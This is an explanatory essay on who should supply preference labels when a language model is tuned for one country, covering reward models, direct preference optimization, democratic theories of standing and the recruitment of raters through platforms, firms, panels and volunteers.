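# Who Should Supply Preference Labels When a Model Is Tuned for One Country

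## What is a preference label, and how does it change a model?

A preference label records which of two or more responses to the same prompt a person judged better. The responses come from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. The people who compare them, called raters, are usually paid. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to adjust the model until it tends to produce the kind of response raters chose, a process called preference tuning.

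A model needs further tuning because the first and largest stage of training teaches it only to continue a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives an example. Before any further tuning, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a fully tuned model of the same size, answered in two sentences. Developers tune a model in stages. They train it on written examples of questions and good answers, which teach the format, and then on preference labels, which shape tone, length, warmth and many other qualities that are hard to set down as rules. Labels suit these qualities because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than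 to write a good one. A label is also relative, so the chosen response may be wrong if the alternatives were worse.

### From a prompt to a reward

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to show how two groups of chatbot users can want different replies. One group prefers a spiritual reply (A) that affirms the user's faith and expresses hope that it will bring strength. The other prefers a secular reply (B) that says something like "healing takes time."

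To get labels, the developer gives the model the same prompt several times. The replies differ because a language model picks each next word partly at random, and a rater then chooses among these candidate responses. Some projects show two candidates and a scale running from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. If the scale has eight steps, it has no midpoint, so raters cannot declare a tie, though developers then reduce the answer to A or B for training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later work, raters ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking nine responses to one prompt yields 36 pairwise comparisons. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and any two of them agreed on roughly 73% of comparisons.

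No team of raters can judge every reply that a model might ever write. Developers therefore train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward. What links that number to the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical treatment of paired comparisons:

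P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between those rewards. The probability is one half when the gap is zero and rises towards one as the gap grows.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies and 70 choose A. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the best fit for this pair is the gap at which the formula returns 0.7. That gap is the log odds that a rater prefers A, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 0.85 and 0 describe the same preference as rewards of 10.85 and 10. Developers rarely have 100 raters for one pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so a reward model has to infer the 70% from many similar prompts.

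A gap of 0.85 can come from very different groups of raters. Every rater might lean mildly towards the spiritual reply and choose it seven times in ten, or 70 devout raters might always choose it while 30 firmly secular raters never do. The reward model gives the same gap in both cases unless the developer records who gave which label and builds a model that uses the record. The gap also depends on the rater pool, meaning all the raters whose labels go into the dataset. If the developer had hired a pool in which 30 of 100 chose the spiritual reply, the gap would be −0.85 and the secular reply would score higher. An evenly split pool would give a gap of zero.

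### From a reward to a changed model

The next step in the original recipe is reinforcement learning. The language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only for text that resembles what raters saw. Lambert explains that without enough restraint, the reward can keep rising while the replies get worse.

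How far does a gap of 0.85 move the model? Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the exact solution to this balance between reward and penalty:

tuned probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B. With β at 1, a reward gap of 0.85 turns even odds into odds of 7 to 3, the same split as among the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds become 7/3 raised to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weak penalty can still turn a 70% majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. The reward also depends on the prompt, so a user who mentions a church or a mosque may still get a different reply, while users who mention neither get the majority's choice by default.

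Tuning on preference labels can make a model much more appealing to raters. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the responses of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A second group of raters, who had supplied no training labels, favoured the tuned models at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the models had not merely picked up the first group's quirks. However, both groups came through the same hiring firms, so the result is weak evidence about other populations.

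Many developers now leave out the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization, comes from the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, who noticed that the equation above also works in reverse. If a reward determines the best tuned model, then any tuned model implies a reward: β times the logarithm of how much more likely a reply has become since tuning began, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the extra term cancels. That leaves

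P(A beats B) = logistic( β ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β ln(p(B)/p₀(B)) )

where p is a reply's probability under the model in training and p₀ its probability under the starting model. The developer can now fit the language model to the labels directly. Each label raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, and the push is stronger where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding single-turn dialogue.

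Direct preference optimization is simple, which has made it common among developers who tune models for a particular language or region. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of open models centred on Arabic, describes using it on more than 200,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and lists ALLaM and Fanar, two other Arabic-centred models, as earlier examples of its use. The method removes the separate reward model but depends on the labels just as much, so seventy labels for A and thirty for B still imply a reward gap of 0.85.

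Labels can also come from an AI model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced one class of human labels with the output of a model working from a constitution, a written list of principles. The researchers first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained it on the rewritten versions. Next, they gave a second model a conversation, two candidate responses, and one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the second model assigned to the two responses became the label, so a label could be 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other instead of a simple choice between them. The remaining steps, training a reward model and reinforcement learning, were unchanged.

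Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied some of the labels. A constitution also doesn't settle every case. A wise and polite person might send either reply to the grieving user, so under a principle of that kind the choice depends on the comparing model's existing leanings. A principle about when to mention religion would settle it, but somebody has to write that principle. Bai and colleagues called their own list fairly ad hoc and thought that a wider set of stakeholders should redevelop such principles and adapt them to the place where a model will operate. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had a sample of American adults propose and vote on the principles, which requires the developer to define which public to consult.

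### Where people's views enter

Other people narrow what a rater's choice can be about before the rater makes it, but discussions of who trains a chatbot tend to focus on the choice itself.

The prompts determine which subjects get labels. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers trying out OpenAI's models, who had come off a waiting list that began with the company's own employees. Over 96% of the resulting dataset was in English. If no prompt is about a funeral, no rater of any nationality can directly teach the model how to speak about one.

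Raters can choose only among the candidate responses they are shown. A rater in a devout town who sees four secular replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" will pick the best secular reply, and the dataset won't show that a religious reply was missing.

The rater then chooses a response, and that choice reflects the judgement of both the rater and whoever wrote the rater's instructions. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues asked raters to choose the more harmless response, and raters often rewarded evasive answers. For a later study, they told raters to prefer a response that engaged with the question and explained its objection. The measured difference in harmlessness between two of their models shrank, which they attribute to the new instructions. Ouyang and colleagues likewise suspect that their models hedged too much because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.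 Hiring raters from a given country therefore does not guarantee that the labels reflect that country's judgement if someone elsewhere wrote the instructions.

### What tuning for a country can mean

A national model is one that a developer builds or tunes mainly for the people of one country. The phrase covers several aims, which require different things from a label.

Language is the most obvious reason to tune a model for one country. A condolence message in Portuguese can be grammatical and still read like a translation from English, and a native speaker will notice. But languages and countries do not match one to one. *Jais 2* serves Arabic, which many countries share, and a single country may need several languages.

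Local knowledge is another aim. The grieving user may also ask which office registers a death, or how many days of leave an employer owes. These questions have correct answers. A rater who does not know them can easily prefer the more fluent of two wrong replies, and adding more such raters would not help.

A country's law may restrict what a chatbot can say about inheritance or medicine, and its customs govern how to address a widow or whether to ask how someone died. Much of this is common knowledge only among people who live there.

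Contested questions of value, such as whether a chatbot should bring up faith with a grieving stranger, are harder because people in the same country disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population on traits such as age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each, some of them written to express traditional or secular values. Preferences varied widely within all five countries. For a prompt about grief, a country may therefore have no single preference for raters to report, and different pools of raters would capture different mixes of its preferences.

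A developer tuning a model for one country must decide whether the preference labels should come from a representative sample of citizens, native speakers wherever they live, specialists, the cheapest available contractors, or an AI model given a list of principles.

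## Whose judgement should count when the model serves a nation?

Before choosing raters, a developer has to decide on the target population, the people whose preferences the developer wants the tuned model to fit. This population can be wider than the rater pool. Children talk to chatbots, and about a quarter of humanity is under 15, yet few people would want seven-year-olds to supply the labels. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the question of whose views to include "standing", a term he borrows from law, and argues that designers must settle it before they collect any data. A vote on who should have a say does not avoid the decision, because somebody must first choose the voters.

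### Candidates for the target population

Citizens are the usual answer, since they are the people who vote in national elections. But in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreign residents far outnumber citizens. If a developer there tunes a model only on citizens' preferences, most people who ask it about a rental contract or unpaid wages will get answers shaped by other people's preferences, sometimes those of landlords and employers.

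A target population of residents would include foreign workers. States commonly deny foreign residents a vote, and Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, suggests that they do so because laws have effects for many years and they are concerned with who will stay. Each version of a chatbot is replaced much sooner. A worker on a three-year contract may outlast several versions, so a short stay is a poor reason to leave that worker out.

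Valentini, an Italian living in Britain, writes in *Who Should Decide?* that being excluded from British general elections seemed acceptable, but being excluded from the 2016 Brexit referendum did not. The referendum threatened the terms on which EU citizens had moved to Britain, and including them would have been easy. By the same reasoning, foreign residents have a strong claim to shape how a model handles questions about visas or labour rights, and a weaker claim over how it talks about the country's founding.

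A company may prefer to count the judgement of its expected users. But that group changes with the product, because people whom an early version serves badly stop using it, and their preferences are then no longer counted. The group also leaves out people who never use the model but are affected by it, such as a patient whose doctor uses it to draft letters. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive from its occupants alone. It may learn to go faster than everyone else would like, because the occupants save time while other people breathe the exhaust.

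A model sold mainly on its Arabic or Portuguese is naturally aimed at speakers of that language, but they live in more than one country. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) is useful here because it separates a decision's domain (where and to whom it applies), its constituency (who takes part) and its scope (which questions they settle). Miller thinks democracy works best when the three line up. Suppose a developer tunes a model on labels from Egyptians and then releases it across the Arab world. The domain is now wider than the constituency. To fix this, the developer could recruit raters elsewhere, offer the model only in Egypt, or use the Egyptian labels only for matters that Arabic speakers share, such as formal grammar.

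An emigrant who left in 1985 may be a citizen, speak the language fluently and feel strongly about the country, but not have lived under its laws since. Goodin argues that including unaffected people in a vote usually does no harm, because they will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. He allows that emigrants may be an exception, since their votes may lean one way. An emigrant's labels could well lean towards the slang and manners of 1985.

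Even random labels do harm in preference tuning, because a reward model learns the size of the majority as well as which side won. If 100 people who choose at random join the 100 raters who split 70 to 30 in favour of the spiritual reply to a grieving user, the split becomes 120 to 80. The spiritual reply still wins, but the reward gap falls from about 0.85 to 0.41.

Residents who use the model, or would if it served them well, therefore seem the best default for a national model. Emigrants might help with language. No choice of population protects a minority whose rights the majority would restrict, because the minority will usually be outnumbered in each of these groups, and even a perfectly representative sample will reproduce the majority's hostility.

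### What gives a rater standing?

One reason to consult a rater is that the model affects that person. This argument assumes that tuning a widely used model affects people's interests, which hardly anyone disputes, and that people whose interests a decision affects should share in making it. Democratic theorists call the second assumption the all-affected-interests principle, and Goodin is a leading defender of it. He contrasts it with the view that history or shared sentiment determines who belongs to a nation, and that democracy concerns only how the members then decide. He points out that, on that view, a country that let one person in a thousand vote would be as democratic as one that let every adult vote. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a standard for membership, and Goodin proposes that people whose choices affect one another should decide together.

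It is hard to define the group of people a decision affects, because that depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who takes part. To avoid this circularity, Goodin counts everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect, which includes nearly the whole world. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends a narrower version that counts only people whom a decision actually affects. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle then can't be used to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. A worldwide target population would in any case be of little use for tuning a national model. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that the set of preferences everybody shares shrinks rapidly as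 the number of people grows, until practically nothing is left.

Miller argues against the principle itself. Job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment and can demand due consideration, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Miller ties the right to take part more closely to subjection, which means living under rules that an authority will enforce, because such rules shape a person's whole life and carry a risk of domination.

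A chatbot enforces no laws, but people may still be unable to avoid using it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) discusses an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its designers coerce nobody if users can easily switch to another assistant or walk to a shop, but they might if the assistant had become the standard way to buy food. The same test suits a national model. If it is one app among dozens, people who dislike it can leave, and the developer owes them consideration. If a ministry makes it the only way to get a residence permit, the people who must use it, many of them foreigners, have a much stronger claim to help shape it.

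Stakes also differ from person to person. In a later essay, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin defends giving each person one vote, arguing that a parliament handles so many matters that people's stakes roughly balance out. He doubts that this works for a water board or a school board. A general chatbot resembles a parliament, but a model that only advises asylum seekers is closer to a water board, so asylum seekers could reasonably ask for more than a proportional share of the labels. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions both representative samples and the most affected communities as sources of public input.

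Another reason to consult someone is that they know the subject. Some comparisons have a correct answer, and labels for those should come from the people most likely to recognise it. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much each rater's reliability matters. Suppose 25 raters compare two replies independently and each has a 60% chance of picking the correct one. The majority will be right about 85% of the time. If each rater has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the wrong reply reads more smoothly, the majority will be right about 15% of the time, and hiring more raters will lower that figure.

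Steingrüber and Baum observe that on questions of value, reasonable people disagree about what is right, whether there is a single right answer, and how anyone would find it. A developer who defers to ethicists cannot show the public that their verdicts are correct, the way a lawyer can point to a statute. Defenders of expertise can reply with a decision rule for moral uncertainty, which scores each option under several moral theories, weights the scores by how credible each theory is, and picks the option with the highest total. But the choice of rule and weights also needs a defence, and the public may reject it.

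A third reason is accountability. Whoever decides how a widely used model behaves has power over its users and should therefore answer to them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that AI companies exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define truth and proper behaviour for a global audience.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, explains why good intentions do not remove the problem. He argues that probably no existing moral theory captures the whole truth. Even if a developer had found the true theory, evidence and reason could not persuade everyone to accept it, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. He concludes that the task is to find a fair way to choose principles, and he considers three. The first is to look for principles on which people with different beliefs already agree,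 as many do on human rights. The second is to ask what principles people would choose without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. The third is to have people discuss and vote, which adds legitimacy because they have then actually endorsed the result.

One way to judge a national model is to ask whether people would choose it without knowing their own position in society. Someone who might turn out to be devout or secular, a citizen or a foreign cleaner, has good reason to refuse a model that gives everybody the majority's answer.

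Voters cannot hold individual paid raters accountable, because raters are usually anonymous and voters have no power to remove them. The public can instead hold accountable the people who write the instructions, choose the prompts and decide how to weight each group's labels. Using a democratic procedure also requires justification. Steingrüber and Baum point out that its rules already contain contestable values, such as the equality of votes, and that the principles everyone can accept may be too minimal to guide a model. A government's approval does not supply this justification, since Gabriel denies that merely governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how AI is used there.

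Accountability also means the public can change its mind. Goodin holds that one electorate has no right to bind the next, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends consulting affected populations periodically as laws and attitudes shift. Labels collected in 2023 are therefore a weak basis for tuning a country's model in 2026.

### Four kinds of judgement

These grounds conflict only if one group of raters has to judge everything. Valentini argues that no single rule can determine who should decide, because the answer depends on each practice's purpose. A teacher should set the exam, even though it affects the students more, because teachers tend to set fair exams. A comparison between two chatbot replies can involve four different judgements, each with its own purpose.

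A reply is fluent if it reads as if a native speaker wrote it. Judging this takes skill, which a developer can test before hiring raters. A representative sample would include people who read little or write poorly, and it wouldn't make the judgements more authoritative. Dialect makes fluency harder to judge, because choosing one variety as correct is partly political. A developer who wants the model to handle several varieties needs good speakers of each, and a recent emigrant may judge fluency as well as a resident.

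Questions of local fact and custom include which office registers a death and how long a family receives visitors afterwards. The first needs labellers who know the answer or have time to look it up, and the second needs labellers who practise the custom. In a country with several religions, that means different labellers for different funerals. A representative sample would mostly report what the largest group does, which is wrong for everyone else. Whether people ought to follow a custom is a question of contested values.

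Lawyers should supply the preference labels for questions about what the law says. If most citizens believe that a widow inherits everything and the statute gives her half, a model that agrees with most citizens will harm the widows who rely on it. But lawyers have no special authority on whether the model should volunteer that a law is unjust.

Some questions, such as whether to mention God to a grieving stranger, involve contested values. No test can certify an expert on these questions to everyone's satisfaction. The developer wants to learn what the target population prefers, and so needs a representative sample large enough to show how opinion is divided.

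*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues) provides some evidence for treating values separately. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, rated how important various qualities are in a language model, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Value alignment averaged 54, and the answers varied widely. The participants agreed that fluency matters, but they might still disagree about which reply is fluent. They were also English-speaking online workers. Still, people who disagree about whether a model's values matter are unlikely to agree on what those values should be.

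An ordinary preference label mixes all four judgements. A rater who prefers the secular reply may like its values or its grammar, and the label is the same either way. Developers can reduce the confusion by asking about each quality separately, or by having skilled raters correct the language and facts of both replies before a representative sample compares them. Steingrüber and Baum favour similar hybrids of public and expert judgement. In one version, the public names the considerations that matter and experts add any it missed.

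### Own view or guideline

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking raters for labels. In a descriptive task, raters give their own view, as they would in a survey, while in a prescriptive task they apply a view that someone else has written in a guideline.

To show the difference, they gave 200 Twitter posts to 60 people, randomly split into three groups of 20. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but got only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

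| Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The experiment was small and had people sort posts, which is simpler than comparing chatbot replies, but the gap was strikingly large. With detailed guidelines, people who would otherwise have disagreed gave nearly the same answers, so their labels mostly reflected the guidelines. The control group was told to apply a standard, yet its members agreed no more than people giving personal opinions, which suggests that they fell back on their own views.

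Raters supply national preferences only when the task is descriptive, meaning that it asks for their own judgements. If a company in California writes a detailed guideline and hires a thousand Kenyans to follow it, the labels will largely reflect the company's preferences, as applied by people who understand Kenyan English. That may be a sensible way to buy skilled work, but it gives the company no basis for saying that Kenyans chose how the model behaves.

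Guidelines suit questions of fluency, fact and law, where disagreement usually means that a rater made a mistake or the guideline was unclear. They also help with accountability, since the public can read a guideline and object to it. But *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) found that datasets rarely record which guideline a rater relied on for a given item, so a critic usually cannot trace a bad label to a bad rule. No guideline covers every case, and raters fill the gaps with their own judgement, which is why Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied group of raters even for prescriptive work.

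Descriptive labels have a drawback too, since they require many raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the spread of opinion on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from the target population. They cite one project that collected ratings from 641 people for only 15 examples. A reward model can manage with fewer raters per pair by pooling similar prompts, but pooling doesn't help if the raters, taken together, don't resemble the country. Many projects give raters some instructions and leave the rest to their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground because it neither applies one standard consistently nor measures what a population thinks.

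### When preferences conflict with welfare or rights

Gabriel gives three reasons to doubt that a model should follow the preferences of a country's residents, even if a developer has recorded them accurately. People sometimes prefer what harms them, for example through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how other people live, and some of these are malicious. Finally, their preferences adapt to hardship, so someone who has never had much may have learned not to ask for more. In labels, these problems might appear as a liking for flattery, votes for replies that scold a minority about its rites, or a poor woman's low rating of a reply suggesting she go back to school.

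One response is to give raters better information, for instance by telling them, before they choose, that a confident medical answer is wrong. This addresses ignorance but not malice, since a well-informed person can still wish others harm. Another is to tune the model towards people's interests instead of their preferences. Gabriel finds this attractive because people disagree less about the ingredients of a good life, such as health and education, than about morality in general. But somebody has to decide what is in the poor woman's interest and how to weigh it against other people's. Steingrüber and Baum note that people may know what is good for them better than experts do, though critics can point to cases where voters seem to have acted against their own interests.

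A developer might instead screen out raters with objectionable views. Baum warns that somebody must then define who counts as antisocial, and that ideas of madness have changed a great deal over the centuries. Excluding people also discards their judgement on unrelated matters, though a bigot's opinion of a condolence message or a tax form is as useful as anyone's.

It makes more sense to limit what the labels can decide. Goodin argues that such limits come from democracy itself, because any reason to count people's votes is also a reason to keep genocide off the list of things they can vote for. A developer counts everyone's labels because everyone's interests matter. If 85% of raters want the model to refuse to explain how a religious minority can register a place of worship, that same principle is a reason to disregard them on this question. They are still a good source on how formally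 the model should address them.

The developer still needs to know where the limits lie. Gabriel looks to human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. He concedes that rights against violence and interference have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern what states may do to people, so applying them to a chatbot takes further argument. If a chatbot refuses to tell a married woman how to file for divorce, some people will see a violation of her rights and others will see respect for custom. The developer takes a side on whether rights are at stake both by letting raters settle that question and by taking it away from them.

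The wording of the task can remove part of the conflict. "Which reply would you want?" is about the rater's own preference, while "Which reply is better?" also invites an opinion about what other people should hear. A devout rater may want the spiritual reply when in mourning without wanting to press it on a secular neighbour. If the developer asks only which reply is better, the label cannot show whether the rater was choosing for themselves or for others.

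## How are raters recruited, and who is left out?

After choosing a target population, a developer has to recruit people from it to compare chatbot replies. The developer can post the work on a crowdwork platform, pay an outsourcing firm to supply raters, buy time on a survey panel, ask for volunteers, or collect choices from people who already use a chatbot. Each channel has its own entry requirements, and these largely determine which residents supply no labels.

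### The first rater pools

OpenAI and Anthropic built their early preference datasets with a few dozen people. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired and trained its own raters. The 21 who answered a voluntary survey tended to be White and American.

Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% (about four people) gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. Seven other nationalities, including Albanian and Zimbabwean, had one person each. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simpler prompts in languages they did not speak.

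The company said it could not legally hire by demographic group, so it instead asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. It also favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, both on which texts were sensitive and on which replies were better. A test like this removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones whose taste differs from the researchers'. If a developer in San Francisco decides the correct answers, a Bangladeshi candidate who finds a reply rude for reasons the researchers missed will score lower.

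Anthropic's pool was just as narrow. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes about 30 regular raters, half from Upwork and half US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of this group's comparisons each week, so roughly 15 people in one country made most of the comparisons. Anthropic paid those workers by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations.

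### Crowdwork platforms

On a crowdwork platform, a developer posts a task and eligible workers choose whether to take it. This makes recruitment quick and cheap, but only where the platform has workers. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) reported that people in the United States and India made up over 80% of Mechanical Turk's workforce. The American workers were slightly younger and better educated than the general population, and had lower incomes.

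Kirk and colleagues tried to do better with PRISM, recruiting 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for research studies. Prolific could supply samples of at least 300 people matched to simplified census data on age, gender and ethnicity, but only for the United Kingdom and the United States. Even in these two countries, participants differed somewhat from the census, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

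Elsewhere, Prolific's workers were concentrated in Europe and North America, so a single open call would have filled up with people from those regions. The researchers instead set up 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar share, and balanced men and women where they could. A country needed only two eligible workers to qualify for its own study, which suggests that the platform had few people in some places.

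PRISM's participants lived in 38 countries, though descriptions of the dataset often mention the 75 in which they were born. The country of residence is more relevant to a developer who wants the preferences of a country's residents, because the count of 75 includes countries represented only by emigrants.

PRISM was inexpensive. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 each, so wages for the whole sample came to less than £16,000. Participants had to read and write English, and the sample leaned White, Western and educated. Only about 10% said they were unfamiliar with language models. A Brazilian who speaks only Portuguese and has never tried a chatbot could not have taken part, though a Brazilian national model would presumably be meant for that person too.

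### Outsourcing firms

Outsourcing firms recruit, train and pay raters to a client's specification. Developers use these firms to find raters they can't find on an open platform, and they pay more to do so.

The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues at Meta released with their five-country survey, is a large test of whether a firm can recruit a cross-section of a country's population. In two waves in 2025, a data-labelling company hired 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The raters made 233,319 comparisons in total, and the median rater made 67.

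Raters picked the best of four replies, first to prompts from the researchers and then to prompts they wrote themselves. They were told to rely on personal opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. The labels should therefore reflect the raters' own views, but the raters may not have closely resembled the populations of their countries.

Zhang and colleagues gave the firm targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The ethnicity targets came from censuses or the nearest substitute. The others were based on each country's users of generative AI, who tend to be younger than its residents. The firm could usually invite the right mix, but some groups accepted more often than others. The first wave was unbalanced, so the researchers ran the second to fill the gaps. Even so, 69% of the Indian raters were men, 74% were under 35, and only 4% were 55 or older. Across the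 project, people over 55 had trouble with the labelling software and needed help by live video call, and their work often arrived late or unfinished.

The researchers then used an algorithm to pick a subset of raters in each country that matched the targets for age, gender and ethnicity.

| Country | Raters, full sample | Raters, balanced subset | Men, full → balanced | Some graduate study, full → balanced |
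|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 56% → 53% | 22% → 21% |
| France | 505 | 225 | 50% → 49% | 50% → 48% |
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 69% → 54% | 29% → 29% |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 56% → 53% | 45% → 40% |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 55% → 55% | 42% → 41% |

This kind of balancing works by leaving people out, and in France it left out more than half. It corrected the surplus of Indian men but barely changed education levels, which the algorithm did not try to match. About 41% of the balanced American subset had done some graduate study, while roughly one in seven American adults has a graduate degree. In the balanced Indian subset, about three quarters had completed some form of post-secondary education. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating these subsets as fully representative.

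The surplus of graduates among the raters has two reported causes. Crowdworkers tend to be well educated everywhere, and raters on this project needed some English to read the instructions and to explain their choices so that the firm's managers could check the work. A retired farmer in Bihar might have had firm views on the Hindi replies and still have failed the screening. The developer could remove this barrier by translating the instructions and hiring auditors who read each language, but this would cost more.

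Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sought skilled raters rather than a cross-section for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Over 6,400 raters from 77 countries or regions took part. The outsourcing firm Scale AI supplied raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge scientific answers, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge replies in another language. All had to justify each choice in a sentence or two of English.

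At least three raters judged each pair of replies. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most, then discarded the pair if those three were still far apart. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes in judging code, but it would be a poor way to find out whether people in a country want their chatbot to mention God to a grieving user, because it discards the pairs on which raters disagree most. A dataset can therefore include raters from 77 countries and still provide little evidence of how opinion divides within any of them.

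The two firms' raters also used the scale differently. Scale AI's raters often called one reply better or much better, while Translated's more often called it slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may have trained people differently, though the prompts in other languages may also have been easier. A developer who hired one firm in Egypt and another in Morocco could easily mistake a difference in training for a difference in national preferences. It would help to use the same firm in both countries, or to give some of the same prompts to raters from each firm within one country.

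Raters who make the same comparison equally well can also earn different amounts depending on where they live. Scale AI sets pay by project, required skills and regional cost of living, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on an earlier NVIDIA dataset.

### Survey panels

Survey companies keep lists of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires, with each person's age, education, region and other traits. A client can ask for a sample that matches a country's population on several of these traits. For the five-country survey, Zhang and colleagues used YouGov, which recruited 3,000 adults in each country. YouGov's samples also matched each country on education, which the outsourcing firm could not achieve even after two waves of recruitment.

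The drawback is that a panel member answers a questionnaire and leaves. Each person in this survey judged 20 of 60 prompts, so roughly 1,000 people per country judged each one. That is plenty of people to show how a country divides over a reply to a grieving user, but 60 prompts are far too few to teach a reward model about everything else a chatbot discusses. Community Alignment used 1,146 prompts, which one of Meta's Llama models generated in English before they were translated, and let raters add their own, but far fewer people judged each prompt. Panel companies usually charge by the completed questionnaire, so covering as many prompts with a panel would be expensive.

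Online panels miss people too. Someone who never goes online is unlikely to join one, and matching on age and region does not make those who join typical in other ways. Indian participants had to choose Hindi or English, which also excluded people who read only Tamil or Bengali, though each of those languages has tens of millions of speakers.

A developer can use a panel to check and correct a larger pool of hired raters. If the panel shows that 60% of a country prefers the spiritual reply but only 40% of the hired raters do, the pool is skewed on that subject, and the developer can give more weight to labels from underrepresented groups. This works only if the developer has recorded who gave each label.

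### Volunteers and ordinary users

Volunteers work without pay and can join in large numbers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers used a website to build an open dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. They wrote prompts and most of the replies, scored messages for qualities such as helpfulness and humour, and ranked competing replies.

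Most of those languages had little material. English dominated because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of open-source programmers, and Spanish came second because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had publicised the project. A government that wanted labels in its national language could likewise ask a popular broadcaster to recruit volunteers. The volunteers would then come from that broadcaster's audience, and some might live abroad.

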